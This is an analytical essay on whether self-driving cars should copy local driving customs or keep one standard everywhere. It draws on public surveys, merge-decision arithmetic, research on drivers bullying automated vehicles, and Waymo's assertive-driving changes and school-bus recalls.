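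In all three places, most of the drivers thought that most British drivers are careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. They talked about frequent crashes and impatient motorists, and said they felt unsafe in their own area. When the facilitators presented casualty figures, people mostly took them to confirm what they already believed.

The groups also wanted different things from machines. Drivers in Norfolk wanted an automated vehicle to understand hand signals and headlight flashes, to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to be so cautious that it frustrated everyone else. Non-drivers from the same area wanted it to keep very closely to the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, and to break the law only to avoid an accident. In Stirling, non-drivers wanted automated vehicles to go more slowly than human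 drivers, but to enter roundabouts without hesitating.

These are small groups, and the researchers did not try to measure national opinion. The split between drivers and non-drivers still matters for local adaptation, because a machine that learns from traffic learns almost entirely from drivers.

The interests diverge, for example, when a driver turning out of a busy side road edges forward until somebody on the main road stops, as drivers do in much of London. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, put a similar case to 15 people in two London workshops. A self-driving bus taking passengers to the theatre gets stuck at a junction, with traffic building up behind it, and slowly edges into the oncoming traffic to turn right.

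Suppose the bus carries 40 people and edging out saves each of them 30 seconds, or 20 minutes in total. The people queuing behind save time too. On the main road, nine people in six cars lose five seconds each, or 45 seconds in total. The habit looks excellent if we count only time.

When the bus edges out of the side road, it puts other people at risk. A cyclist on the main road has to brake or swerve, gains nothing, and has no bodywork for protection. Someone crossing the side road on foot has to guess what the bus will do next. A visitor driving along the main road may not know the habit and may not slow down, so the bus has to brake hard and its standing passengers may fall. A poll of everyone at the junction would probably favour edging out, because the bus is full and there is only one cyclist, while a poll of local drivers would leave out the cyclist, the pedestrian and the visitor.

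Reed and colleagues suggest that the safety of people outside a self-driving bus may deserve more weight than that of its passengers, because the passengers chose to use the technology and the people outside may not have. The same argument applies to honking, since people who live beside a junction hear every honk, gain nothing from most of them, and have not agreed to any convention about what honking means.

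### What people ask of a self-driving bus

In late 2022, Reed and colleagues also surveyed people across the United Kingdom, recruited mostly through Facebook, and analysed 1,502 responses. Respondents rated statements about a self-driving bus from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

| Statement about the bus | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| It may take more risks to make up lost time, such as pulling out into a smaller gap | 3.39 |
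| It should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, such as crossing double white lines to pass a cyclist doing 14 mph | 7.68 |
| It should break the rules to avoid a collision, such as crossing double white lines to miss a pedestrian | 7.32 |

On average, respondents wanted the bus to break rules to protect someone, but not to bend them for convenience as human drivers often do.

The statement about the smaller gap is the closest any of these surveys comes to covering merging, but its wording biases the answer because it presents the gap as a risk and gives lateness as the only reason to take it. People in the London workshops considered much the same manoeuvre when the alternative was not getting out at all, and several were sympathetic. One had been on a bus the day before when the driver edged out of a blocked junction, and thought they would otherwise still be sitting there.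 Another would edge out until someone stopped, and wanted a self-driving bus to do the same. A third expected that a self-driving bus would need a different design for London, where drivers have to be aggressive, than for the countryside.

Participants in both workshops were nonetheless uncomfortable with a bus that made risky decisions to keep to its timetable. Reed and colleagues report a view that there should be one safety standard, but that operators should adapt the driving style to the surroundings, which is close to adaptation within limits. With only 15 participants, this is weak evidence at most.

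Opinions on rule-breaking also differed between survey respondents and workshop participants. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let an emergency vehicle pass. But when workshop participants discussed whether the bus should move into a crossing on a red light to let an ambulance through, most preferred it to obey the law. A company could therefore defend either policy by citing only one of these results.

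The "careful and competent" workshops showed more firmly that most people would not accept the average driver as the standard for a machine. The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The researchers attributed much of the acceptance to people learning that the phrase describes something better than average driving. (Nick Reed and Ed Houghton worked on both British studies, so the two are not fully independent.) The government has since taken a similar line. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes that any human driving data used for comparison should represent drivers who follow the traffic rules.

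It's less clear what "better than average" means for manners. In Leicester, some drivers wanted to add "considerate" to the standard and gave letting people out at junctions as an example, while others warned that a driver can cause confusion by being too polite. A driver in Stirling asked whether letting someone out is careful or competent, or just polite. The trade body techUK has pointed out that people in different jurisdictions may understand the phrase differently, and they seem likely to differ over courtesies such as letting others out.

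### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

People who work on automated vehicles seem more relaxed about breaking rules than the British public. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 of them for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). Twelve were from universities and six from industry, and nearly all were based in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. The experts watched a video in which an automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing to the other side of the road, which is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting.

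The interviewers asked what would happen next, but some experts also volunteered what should happen. Several said the car should overtake, because staying behind a cyclist makes the cyclist nervous, frustrates passengers and disrupts the traffic behind, which can create new risks. Only one expert, the sole participant who specialised in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay where it was.

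Reed and colleagues had asked the public almost the same question about double white lines and got the opposite answer. However, the experts could see that the other lane was empty, while survey respondents read only a sentence that mentioned holding up traffic. Beliefs about the law may also have contributed to the difference. One British expert thought the overtake would be legal if the cyclist was riding below 10 mph, but the cyclist in the survey was riding at 14 mph.

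Suryana and colleagues report that several experts wanted automated vehicles to adapt to regional customs without giving up legal or ethical standards. But the case for adaptation comes from only one participant, a Dutch social scientist, who said that customs about yielding vary between regions and that a car should recognise them. The scientist's example was that Dutch and American cyclists may behave differently at pedestrian crossings even though both want to avoid harming anyone.

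One other participant, an American safety consultant, warned against copying unsafe habits and said that a car should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. The consultant also thought that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be more dangerous. These views are consistent if the test is risk rather than legality. But a developer would then have to work out, for each local violation, whether copying it makes the road safer, and the interviews include no method for doing that.

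### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), the best-known study of what people around the world want from self-driving cars, is about crashes. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a car should spare when somebody has to die. In a typical case, which Reed and colleagues quote, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

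Awad and colleagues found that countries fell into three broad clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

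These dilemmas don't help much in deciding how a car should merge. A merging driver weighs a few seconds against a small chance of a dented door, and rarely chooses who will die. The outcome also depends on what the other driver expects and does, whereas the people in the dilemmas don't react to the car. Someone could have firm views on sparing children and no opinion on how small a gap a car may take. Suryana and colleagues cite critics who object more generally that automated vehicles are unlikely to face such stark choices in routine driving.

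Answers to crash dilemmas don't show a settled local view, even within one country. Reed and colleagues asked whether a self-driving bus facing an unavoidable collision with another vehicle should protect its passengers first, even at the expense of other road users. The average answer was 5.23 out of 10, and a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint.

Defenders of the experiment can reply that it showed differences in values, as it was meant to. If populations disagree about whom to protect, they may also disagree about how to share out smaller risks and delays, and a uniform standard would then suit some of them better than others. Ordinary driving involves such trade-offs, as in an example from Suryana and colleagues where a car approaches a crossing with limited visibility. It can slow down to protect anyone who might step out, or keep its speed and save time. A developer has to make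 that choice for a whole fleet, rather than at each crossing as a human driver does.

The result about illegal crossing is the most relevant to everyday traffic, because people in Strasbourg and Nagoya cross on red at very different rates. But a preference about whom to sacrifice is a poor guide to how a car should approach someone crossing on red. A person who would spare a law-abiding pedestrian over one crossing illegally may still want the car to brake for both, which it can usually do on an ordinary street.

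## What happens when a vehicle keeps one standard everywhere?

Researchers know little about how drivers merge in most cities, and people disapprove of many of the habits researchers have recorded. So a developer might reasonably set one standard for every city, covering how much room a car leaves a cyclist, how hard it brakes and how long it waits at a junction.

### The case for one standard

One way of driving is easier to test than dozens. Engineers who find a fault in one city can correct it in all of them, and officials in a new city can look at the cars' record in earlier ones. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but those miles are good evidence about a new city only if the cars drive there much as they did before.

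Testing a car in one city shows how it behaves, but crashes also depend on how the people around it react, and that may differ in the next city. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. They counted crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars had 3% more, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Human drivers account for much of this variation, since they crashed nearly twice as often per mile in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to start.

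With a single standard, people can also learn how the vehicles behave once, rather than again in each city. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through the traffic while tourists hesitate or dash, because only residents know how the drivers will behave. A tourist from Toronto would have less to learn about a self-driving car in Rome if it drove the same way in both cities.

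Passengers seem to like consistency too. Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* and found that they valued consistent driving. Some thought the cars were safer than human drivers because they were cautious and obeyed the law, while others felt anxious about having less control. But the interviewees were passengers, and someone crossing in front of the car may care about other things.

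People can learn a car's habits only if they recognise the car and meet it fairly often. Until then, they will judge it by local custom. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' expectations, including those that come from local driving cultures. These two requirements can conflict. If robotaxis wait at a merge where local custom is to go, a commuter who has seen a hundred of them do so can predict that the next one will wait too, but a driver who has never met one has no reason to expect it.

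The argument from equal protection doesn't depend on prediction. Suppose a fleet passed cyclists at 1.5 metres in Toronto but at 80 centimetres in Madrid (both distances are invented), because the developer had matched its passing distance to what drivers do in each city. A cyclist in Madrid could fairly ask why the company takes more care of cyclists in Toronto. Even if people in Madrid are used to closer passes, that doesn't mean they have agreed to the risk.

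The argument for keeping one standard everywhere works better for the space a vehicle leaves around others than for courtesies such as yielding. A cyclist is safer with more room in any city. But waiting at a merge makes nobody safer if the driver behind expects the car to go, so the same behavior could carry different risks in different places.

A shared standard also repeats any mistake across the whole fleet. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles (Fortune, 2026). The city's head of emergency management complained that responders had to move the cars themselves. Human drivers would have reacted to the dead signals in different ways. But a fleet that followed different norms in each city could also fail all at once if its cars shared the same software, so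 the power cut is mainly a warning about large fleets.

### When is it worth pushing in?

A developer can lose by ignoring local habits at a merge. Suppose a car scores 1 if it pushes in and the other driver yields, −C if it pushes in and the other driver doesn't, and 0 if it waits. If the other driver yields with probability p, pushing in scores p − (1 − p)C on average, which is better than waiting only when p is greater than C/(1 + C).

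The numbers in this example are illustrative. In a city where people push in, 90% of drivers yield, compared with 20% in a city where people wait. If the harm from a failed attempt is 4 times the benefit of a successful one, pushing in is worthwhile only where more than 80% of drivers yield. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the threshold is about 95%.

| Average result of pushing in | City where 90% yield | City where 20% yield |
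|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt costs 4 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| A failed attempt costs 20 | −1.1 | −15.8 |

If a failed attempt to push in does 4 times as much harm as a successful one does good, the car should push in where 90% of drivers yield and wait where 20% do. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the car should wait in both cities, so the developer doesn't need to know which city it is in. With these two probabilities, local knowledge changes the decision only if the harm is between 0.25 and 9 times the benefit. Below that range the car should push in in both cities, and above it the car should wait in both.

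If a vehicle tries to follow a local norm and fails in slow traffic, it may stop at an awkward angle and annoy somebody, but the same failure on a motorway may cause a serious crash. Local knowledge is therefore most useful in encounters where a mistake is fairly harmless, and a developer may lose nothing by ignoring it in dangerous encounters.

A developer who must use one rule in both cities should usually choose waiting. With a penalty of 4, waiting gives up 0.5 per merge in the city where most people yield, while pushing in loses 3 per merge in the other city. Pushing in would be better only if the fleet made more than six times as many merges in the first city as in the second.

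However, a car that waits may hold up the traffic behind it or never get in at all. If the loss from waiting is W, pushing in is better once p is greater than (C − W)/(1 + C). With C at 20 and W at 3, the threshold drops from 95% to 81%, so the car should again push in where 90% yield.

The car can also edge over slightly and watch how the driver beside it responds, rather than rely on the city's average. Suppose 90% of drivers who are going to yield ease off first, and 5% of the others do too. In a city where only 20% of drivers yield, a driver who eases off has about an 82% chance of yielding. In a city where 90% yield, the chance is over 99%. If pushing in wrongly does 4 times as much harm as pushing in successfully does good, the car can use the same rule in both cities and go when the other driver eases off. It will push in more often in the second city without any local setting, because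 more drivers there ease off. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, an 82% chance is not enough, and the rule works only in the second city.

So a uniform standard has much smaller drawbacks if the car responds to individual drivers. This assumes that easing off means the same thing everywhere, and the contrast between British and German slip roads suggests it may not.

### The freezing robot

A car that keeps waiting for a safe gap may never move. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the same problem in robots that move through crowds and called it the "freezing robot" problem. The robot forecasts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

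The robot freezes because its software predicts people's movements as if the robot were not there. In a dense crowd, people make room for each other, and a path often opens only after somebody has started along it. More accurate predictions of each person's movements won't help much if they leave out how that person will react to the robot. In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation, and they developed a prediction method that does so.

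In dense traffic where drivers merge by pushing into small gaps, a car that waits for five clear metres could be stuck at the end of its lane until rush hour is over.

To count on cooperation, though, the developer has to estimate how likely other drivers are to yield, which is the probability p in the merge calculation. If the developer sets p from the city where 90% yield, the car will be dangerous where 20% do. Freezing is safer than expecting too much cooperation. Counting on cooperation therefore still requires some local knowledge, unless the car can learn enough from watching the driver next to it.

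### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

People may also take advantage of a standard that is cautious and well known. Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, compares a crossing without a signal to the game of chicken. Pedestrians usually hold back because there is a small chance that the driver won't stop.

The merge formula also applies to pedestrians, who have less reason to wait for a car the more reliably it stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pedestrian gains 1 by stepping out and loses 1,000 in a collision. Stepping out is then worthwhile only when the chance that the car stops is above 99.9%. By this formula, a pedestrian should wait if they think 99% of human drivers would stop, but should step out every time if the cars they face stop 99.99% of the time.

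Legal liability pushes manufacturers the same way. Maclean's noted in its account of the game that Volvo and Google have promised to accept liability for collisions involving their automated cars. A company that pays for every collision will want its cars to stop whenever there is any doubt.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. According to a summary from UC Santa Cruz, slow progress through cities may put people off automated cars. But pedestrians and cyclists would gain. TransportXtra quotes Millard-Ball as suggesting that cyclists could ride confidently on streets without cycle lanes and that parents might let children play on residential streets. And where pedestrians already have legal priority at a crossing, a car that always stops is only doing what the law requires.

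The prediction depends on people knowing which cars are automated. Millard-Ball points out, according to The Drive, that pedestrians who can't tell may keep waiting as before. Today's robotaxis are easy to spot by their exposed sensors and the company names on their doors, but most other cars on the street still have human drivers.

Always stopping for pedestrians who cross on red would also delay a car more in some cities than in others. The car would rarely have to stop for them in Nagoya, where few people cross on red, but its trips could be much slower in Strasbourg, where many do.

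### Do people take advantage?

Companies that test automated vehicles have complained of bullying for years. NOLN's *People Are Bullying Uber's Self-Driving Cars* (2019) reported that Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, said people felt they could be more aggressive towards its cars because the company would allow it. It also reported that the cars' cameras had caught some of this behaviour. An executive's complaint doesn't establish how common the behaviour was, or whether the same drivers treated other people any better.

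Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea for *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* The drivers reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully other human drivers. Reported intentions to drive aggressively were stronger among Chinese drivers than Korean drivers, among men than women, and among younger drivers than older ones. If people act on these intentions, the same cautious car would be bullied more in some countries than in others. But the respondents only answered eleven questions, and many may never have encountered an automated car. The researchers were also unsure whether the bullying incidents reported from test drives were isolated.

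Liu (2022) later set out two rival hypotheses. The first is that people apply their social habits to machines without thinking, and so treat them as politely as they treat people. The second is that people remain aware that a machine isn't a person and feel less obliged to be polite to it. The survey results fit the second better. Chinese researchers are still studying intentions. *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles* (Wang, Xiao and Liang, 2026) examines the psychology behind drivers' intention to bully at junctions without signals, and assesses whether communication between vehicles could reduce it.

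*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence of behaviour from an online game, although nobody in it was in danger. In the game, 55 Americans each played 20 rounds in which they and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. Whoever started nearer the bridge had the right of way, but the car would back off if the player drove onto the bridge anyway.

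Of the 55 players, 47 took the bridge out of turn at least once. In the group of 18 whose car was always cautious, 16 players did this, and all 16 did it again. One player explained that the other car had been "completely submissive". Players in the always-cautious group mostly knew that it was unfair. Only 32% described their own driving as fair, while 91% described the car's as fair.

### Punishing the bullies

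Cooper and colleagues tested a remedy on the other 37 players. It was based on the "folk theorem" of game theory, which holds that players who meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperating by threatening later punishment. When a player took the bridge out of turn, the car honked. In the next round it crept across the bridge, honking throughout and blocking the player for 18 seconds. If the player then took turns, the car went back to cooperating.

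The researchers wanted a limited punishment that would reduce the car's own payoff as little as possible. They therefore computed the car's best strategy for keeping the player to at most 2 cents, assuming the player responded as well as possible. They call this a Stackelberg punishment. With no cap on the player's earnings, the car's best strategy was to take the bridge first every time. The harshest punishment available was to block the bridge forever.

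Of the 31 players in this group who bullied the car once, 17 did so again, compared with all 16 in the control group. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 experiments. Most players stopped after a few rounds, and 73% of the group described their own driving as fair.

This seems unlikely to work on a street. The players met the same car 20 times in a row, while a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may not meet that car again for months. A company could have its whole fleet recognise number plates, but then it would be keeping records on the public to punish them. A car that blocks a road for 18 seconds also delays everyone behind it, and people who live nearby have to listen to the horn. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of honking and blocking, and they leave open how the punishment would work alongside a real car's safety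 rules.

To punish drivers, the car must also identify who is in the wrong. The rule was clear on the bridge, but at the Belgian junction without signs, a car programmed with the written rule would punish drivers for following a local custom. Even when the driver is at fault, someone would have to justify letting a taxi company punish them.

### Two sets of expectations

Trouble can arise even when nobody is taking advantage of the vehicle. Philosophers who study mixed traffic, in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, attribute this to differences in how automated cars and human drivers behave and form expectations. In their account, automated cars optimise for safety, fuel and travel time and follow the rules strictly. Human drivers "satisfice", meaning they drive just well enough to get where they are going, and they bend the rules on the way. An automated car might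 stay behind a cyclist, or keep waiting at a junction, when the driver behind expects it to move.

Automated cars and human drivers also have trouble predicting each other. The car has to infer what a driver will do from speed, position and acceleration, and can't exchange a glance or a wave. Drivers have formed their expectations from encounters with other human drivers, so they need a separate set for automated cars, and switching between the two takes mental effort. The philosophers conclude that clashing driving styles and unreliable expectations will make crashes more likely.

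This description fits the cars of the late 2010s better than current ones. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* notes that Waymo has been making its cars drive more like people. But a car that drove the same way in every city would still have the problem wherever local driving differed from its own.

### Who runs into whom

If automated cars stop when the drivers behind expect them to go, those drivers should hit them more often. Early crash reports seemed to support this. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes in San Francisco between late 2019 and late 2022, when companies were testing with a human supervisor. The most common type, at 29%, was another vehicle hitting the automated one from behind, though 42% of the reports gave no type. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level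 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites an earlier study in which automated vehicles were more prone to rear-end collisions when the software was driving than when a person was.

If a car seldom hits anything, the crashes that other people cause will make up most of its record, even if their rate is low. Teoh and colleagues calculated rates per mile for two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its margin of error runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The cars may therefore have had no advantage in being rear-ended, but a large disadvantage is unlikely.

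Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the numbers of striking and struck vehicles across all the American operators. For human-driven vehicles in rear-end crashes, the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless vehicles in the more severe rear-end crashes, it was 0.121, or about one striking for every eight struck. Teoh and colleagues counted 2 striking and 13 struck, a similar ratio of 0.15. A low ratio could mean that these cars rarely hit others, that others often hit them, or both.

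Jang found no sign that driving style was increasing the number of struck cars. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were standing still at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, so unusual stopping doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The test is narrow, because a car that brakes sharply but is still rolling when hit would not count as standing still.

But in two other types of crash, the driverless car was stationary far more often than human-driven cars in the same position. When two vehicles going the same way scraped sides, the figures were 65% for driverless cars and 6% for human-driven ones. When one vehicle turned into another's path, they were 42% and 5%. The driverless cars may have stopped where other drivers expected them to keep moving, but they may just as well have stopped because their sensors had detected the other vehicle coming.

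Waymo's own figures also show a smaller advantage in front-to-rear crashes than in most other types. An earlier version of its public data counts crashes that set off an airbag, regardless of who was at fault. In that data, Waymo reported 17 front-to-rear crashes where human drivers would have had 26, a difference that was not statistically significant. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the figures were 8 and 118. This makes sense if a careful car can avoid most dangers ahead of it but can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

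These comparisons may understate how often hesitant driving causes rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded 78% of the reported incidents, including 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes, as too minor for a reasonable person to report. If hesitant driving mostly causes slow bumps, most of the evidence would be in those excluded incidents, but human drivers report too few of their own bumps to allow a good comparison. Also, nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slow streets may produce fewer rear-end crashes serious enough to report.

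So the data don't show that caution causes other drivers to run into automated cars, and they make a large effect on serious crashes unlikely. Caution might still cause minor crashes. An operator could test this by varying how gently its cars brake or how long they hesitate on the same streets. None of these studies measured how much the cars' driving differed from local driving, so to learn whether local expectations matter, the operator would have to repeat the trial in cities with different driving habits.

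### Changing the human drivers instead

When automated cars and human drivers clash, engineers usually propose making the cars drive more like people. Some philosophers who study mixed traffic point out that a company could also keep a person involved in the driving, or a government could make people drive more like the machines, for example by requiring speed limiters or locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. They advise against copying human habits that are illegal or immoral, and would use the better conduct as the standard, whether it comes from people or machines.

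Keeping a person involved isn't much use to a driverless taxi company, although staff can give its cars some help remotely. Changing how people drive would suit a uniform standard well, because the cars could keep their settings while human drivers adapted to them. Drivers would object that speed limiters take away their freedom. The philosophers reply that nobody has a legal or moral right to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. They also argue that once automated driving is clearly safer, people who still drive themselves have a duty to take extra precautions.

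All these strategies can reduce safety, autonomy or accountability. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* interprets these problems as a loss of human control over parts of the traffic system, and proposes designs that keep people in control without requiring them to do much of the driving.

Taking the better conduct as the standard works for speeding and drunk driving, where one side is plainly behaving worse. It helps less at a merge, where drivers would still have to work out who goes first even if every car had a speed limiter. Pushing in gently in a city where everyone expects it is no worse than waiting in a city where everyone expects that, so there is no moral reason to make either habit the standard for both.

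## What happens when a vehicle drives as the locals do?

If neither way of merging is better in itself, a company could have its cars merge the way people do in each city. It could also have them follow other local habits, such as how long to wait behind a stopped truck, whether to stop completely at an empty junction, and how fast to drive. American companies have put several human driving habits into their software since 2020, and regulators have objected to some of them.

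### The case for fitting in

A car that follows local habits can save other people much time. Suppose a delivery truck blocks a lane for three minutes on a street with a double center line, and the lane carries 400 cars an hour (the numbers are invented). If a robotaxi waits behind the truck instead of crossing the line, about 20 cars collect behind it. They wait a minute and a half on average, or 30 minutes in total. Some of their drivers will lose patience and cross the line themselves, passing several vehicles on the wrong side of the road instead of one. A car that strictly obeys the rule may therefore cause more illegal overtaking than one that briefly breaks it.

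Following local habits can also prevent surprises, sometimes without breaking any law. At the Belgian junction without signs, many drivers on the busy road didn't expect to give way. An automated vehicle coming from the quiet road could legally wait for them, even though it had priority. A company can adopt this habit much more easily than one that breaks the rules, such as pushing ahead of someone with priority. But most drivers at that junction did follow the written rule, and a car that always waited would puzzle them.

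The third argument is that respect for a city's people includes respect for how they have worked out to share their streets, and a company based elsewhere has no obvious standing to replace their customs with its own. This is persuasive for harmless customs, such as who reverses when two cars meet in a narrow street, but less so for customs that serve some residents at the expense of others. *Honking at Waymos* (Plocek, 2026) quotes a Streetsblog report that Waymo told advocates it was "too high a bar" to expect its cars to respect bike lanes, because customers expect to get out there. Cyclists then have to ride around the stopped car.

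### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars used to be known for waiting. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a regular passenger in San Francisco said her car once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture. She stopped taking Waymos downtown. Other road users also complained that the cars hesitated too long when merging, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro*.

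During 2025, people noticed a change in how the cars drove. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who has been documenting their behaviour, saw much more anticipation and assertiveness. SFist described cars that began rolling at a crossing when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, which many human drivers do although it is technically against the rules. Bindley reported a car at a four-way stop that set off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and then changed lanes without signalling.

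Waymo confirmed that it had changed the driving style on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the cars needed to be "confidently assertive" for the company to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because passive cars disrupt traffic. Ludwick's example was the stopped delivery truck. The rules forbid both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic, so Waymo's cars now go round the truck as a human driver would.

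David Margines, another product manager at Waymo, argued that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". He also said that Waymo's data showed the change had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

The new style should suit drivers who have never encountered a Waymo, but people in San Francisco had spent years learning that Waymos wait. One pedestrian told Bindley he was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front, though he had presumably seen human drivers do this many times. When a company changes how its cars drive, some of what people have learned about them becomes wrong, and pedestrians can't tell which version of the software an approaching car is running.

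The passenger who told the furniture story was happier. She now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass closer to other cars than she likes. These are individual impressions, and a newspaper story about surprising behaviour will feature surprising examples.

This is also a doubtful example of local adaptation in the strict sense. Ludwick gave San Francisco's busy streets as the reason, but a car can drive more like people in general without driving differently in San Francisco and Phoenix. Neither executive described separate settings for each city.

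### Design or mistake?

An assertive car can also break the law by mistake. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign that forbade it. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo employee apologised through its loudspeaker. Police in California could not then ticket a car without a driver, although a law that took effect in July 2026 makes operators answerable. Waymo declined to discuss specific incidents with Bindley, so nobody outside the company can be sure why the car turned, but the apology and the lack of any obvious reason to program such a turn suggest a mistake.

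The remedy depends on whether the company deliberately copied a local habit or the software failed. The public can argue about whether the company should have copied the habit, but when the software has failed, everyone agrees on what the car should have done, and engineers have to find out why it didn't.

Waymo's school-bus incidents show how designing a car not to hold up certain vehicles can lead it to break the law. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly stopped for such buses but drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles,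 including public buses and school buses. New software, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus they had stopped for, and moved off to get out of its way.

The fault arose from a feature that was meant to be considerate and had worked alongside school buses until the prediction software changed. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and there were no collisions. In November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying put for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of the way. In December it filed a recall, which for software means a formal notice to the regulator and an update.

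Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a regulator referred to 19 documented incidents and asked whether Waymo had done so (Topka, 2025). Waymo's chief safety officer responded to the criticism by pointing to the company's record with pedestrians and conceding that its cars should behave better (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

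After the update, a Waymo passed another bus for a different reason. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin one morning in January 2026. Three human drivers went past. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth human driver passed. The assistant answered "No", the Waymo drove on, and the car behind it followed.

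Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. A car that copied the drivers around it would also have passed, and sooner than the Waymo did. The Waymo was the only vehicle on that stretch of road behaving properly until a person gave it a wrong answer, which led it to pass the bus as well.

NHTSA is still examining whether the update worked, in an inquiry it opened in November 2026 that covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta have also reported six violations. Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

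The table sorts the main cases by what the companies and investigators have disclosed, and includes a Tesla feature for comparison.

| Behaviour | Known explanation | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo crosses a double line to pass a stopped truck | Waymo gives this as an example of common sense | Yes |
| Waymo starts rolling before a pedestrian has left the crossing | Waymo confirms a more assertive style in general | Probably |
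| Waymo makes an illegal U-turn in San Bruno | None given; an employee apologised | Probably not |
| Waymo slows at a stop sign without halting | One second-hand report; Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully | Unconfirmed |
| Waymo leaves a school bus too early, autumn 2025 | New prediction software upset a feature for not blocking buses | No |
| Waymo passes a school bus, January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | No |
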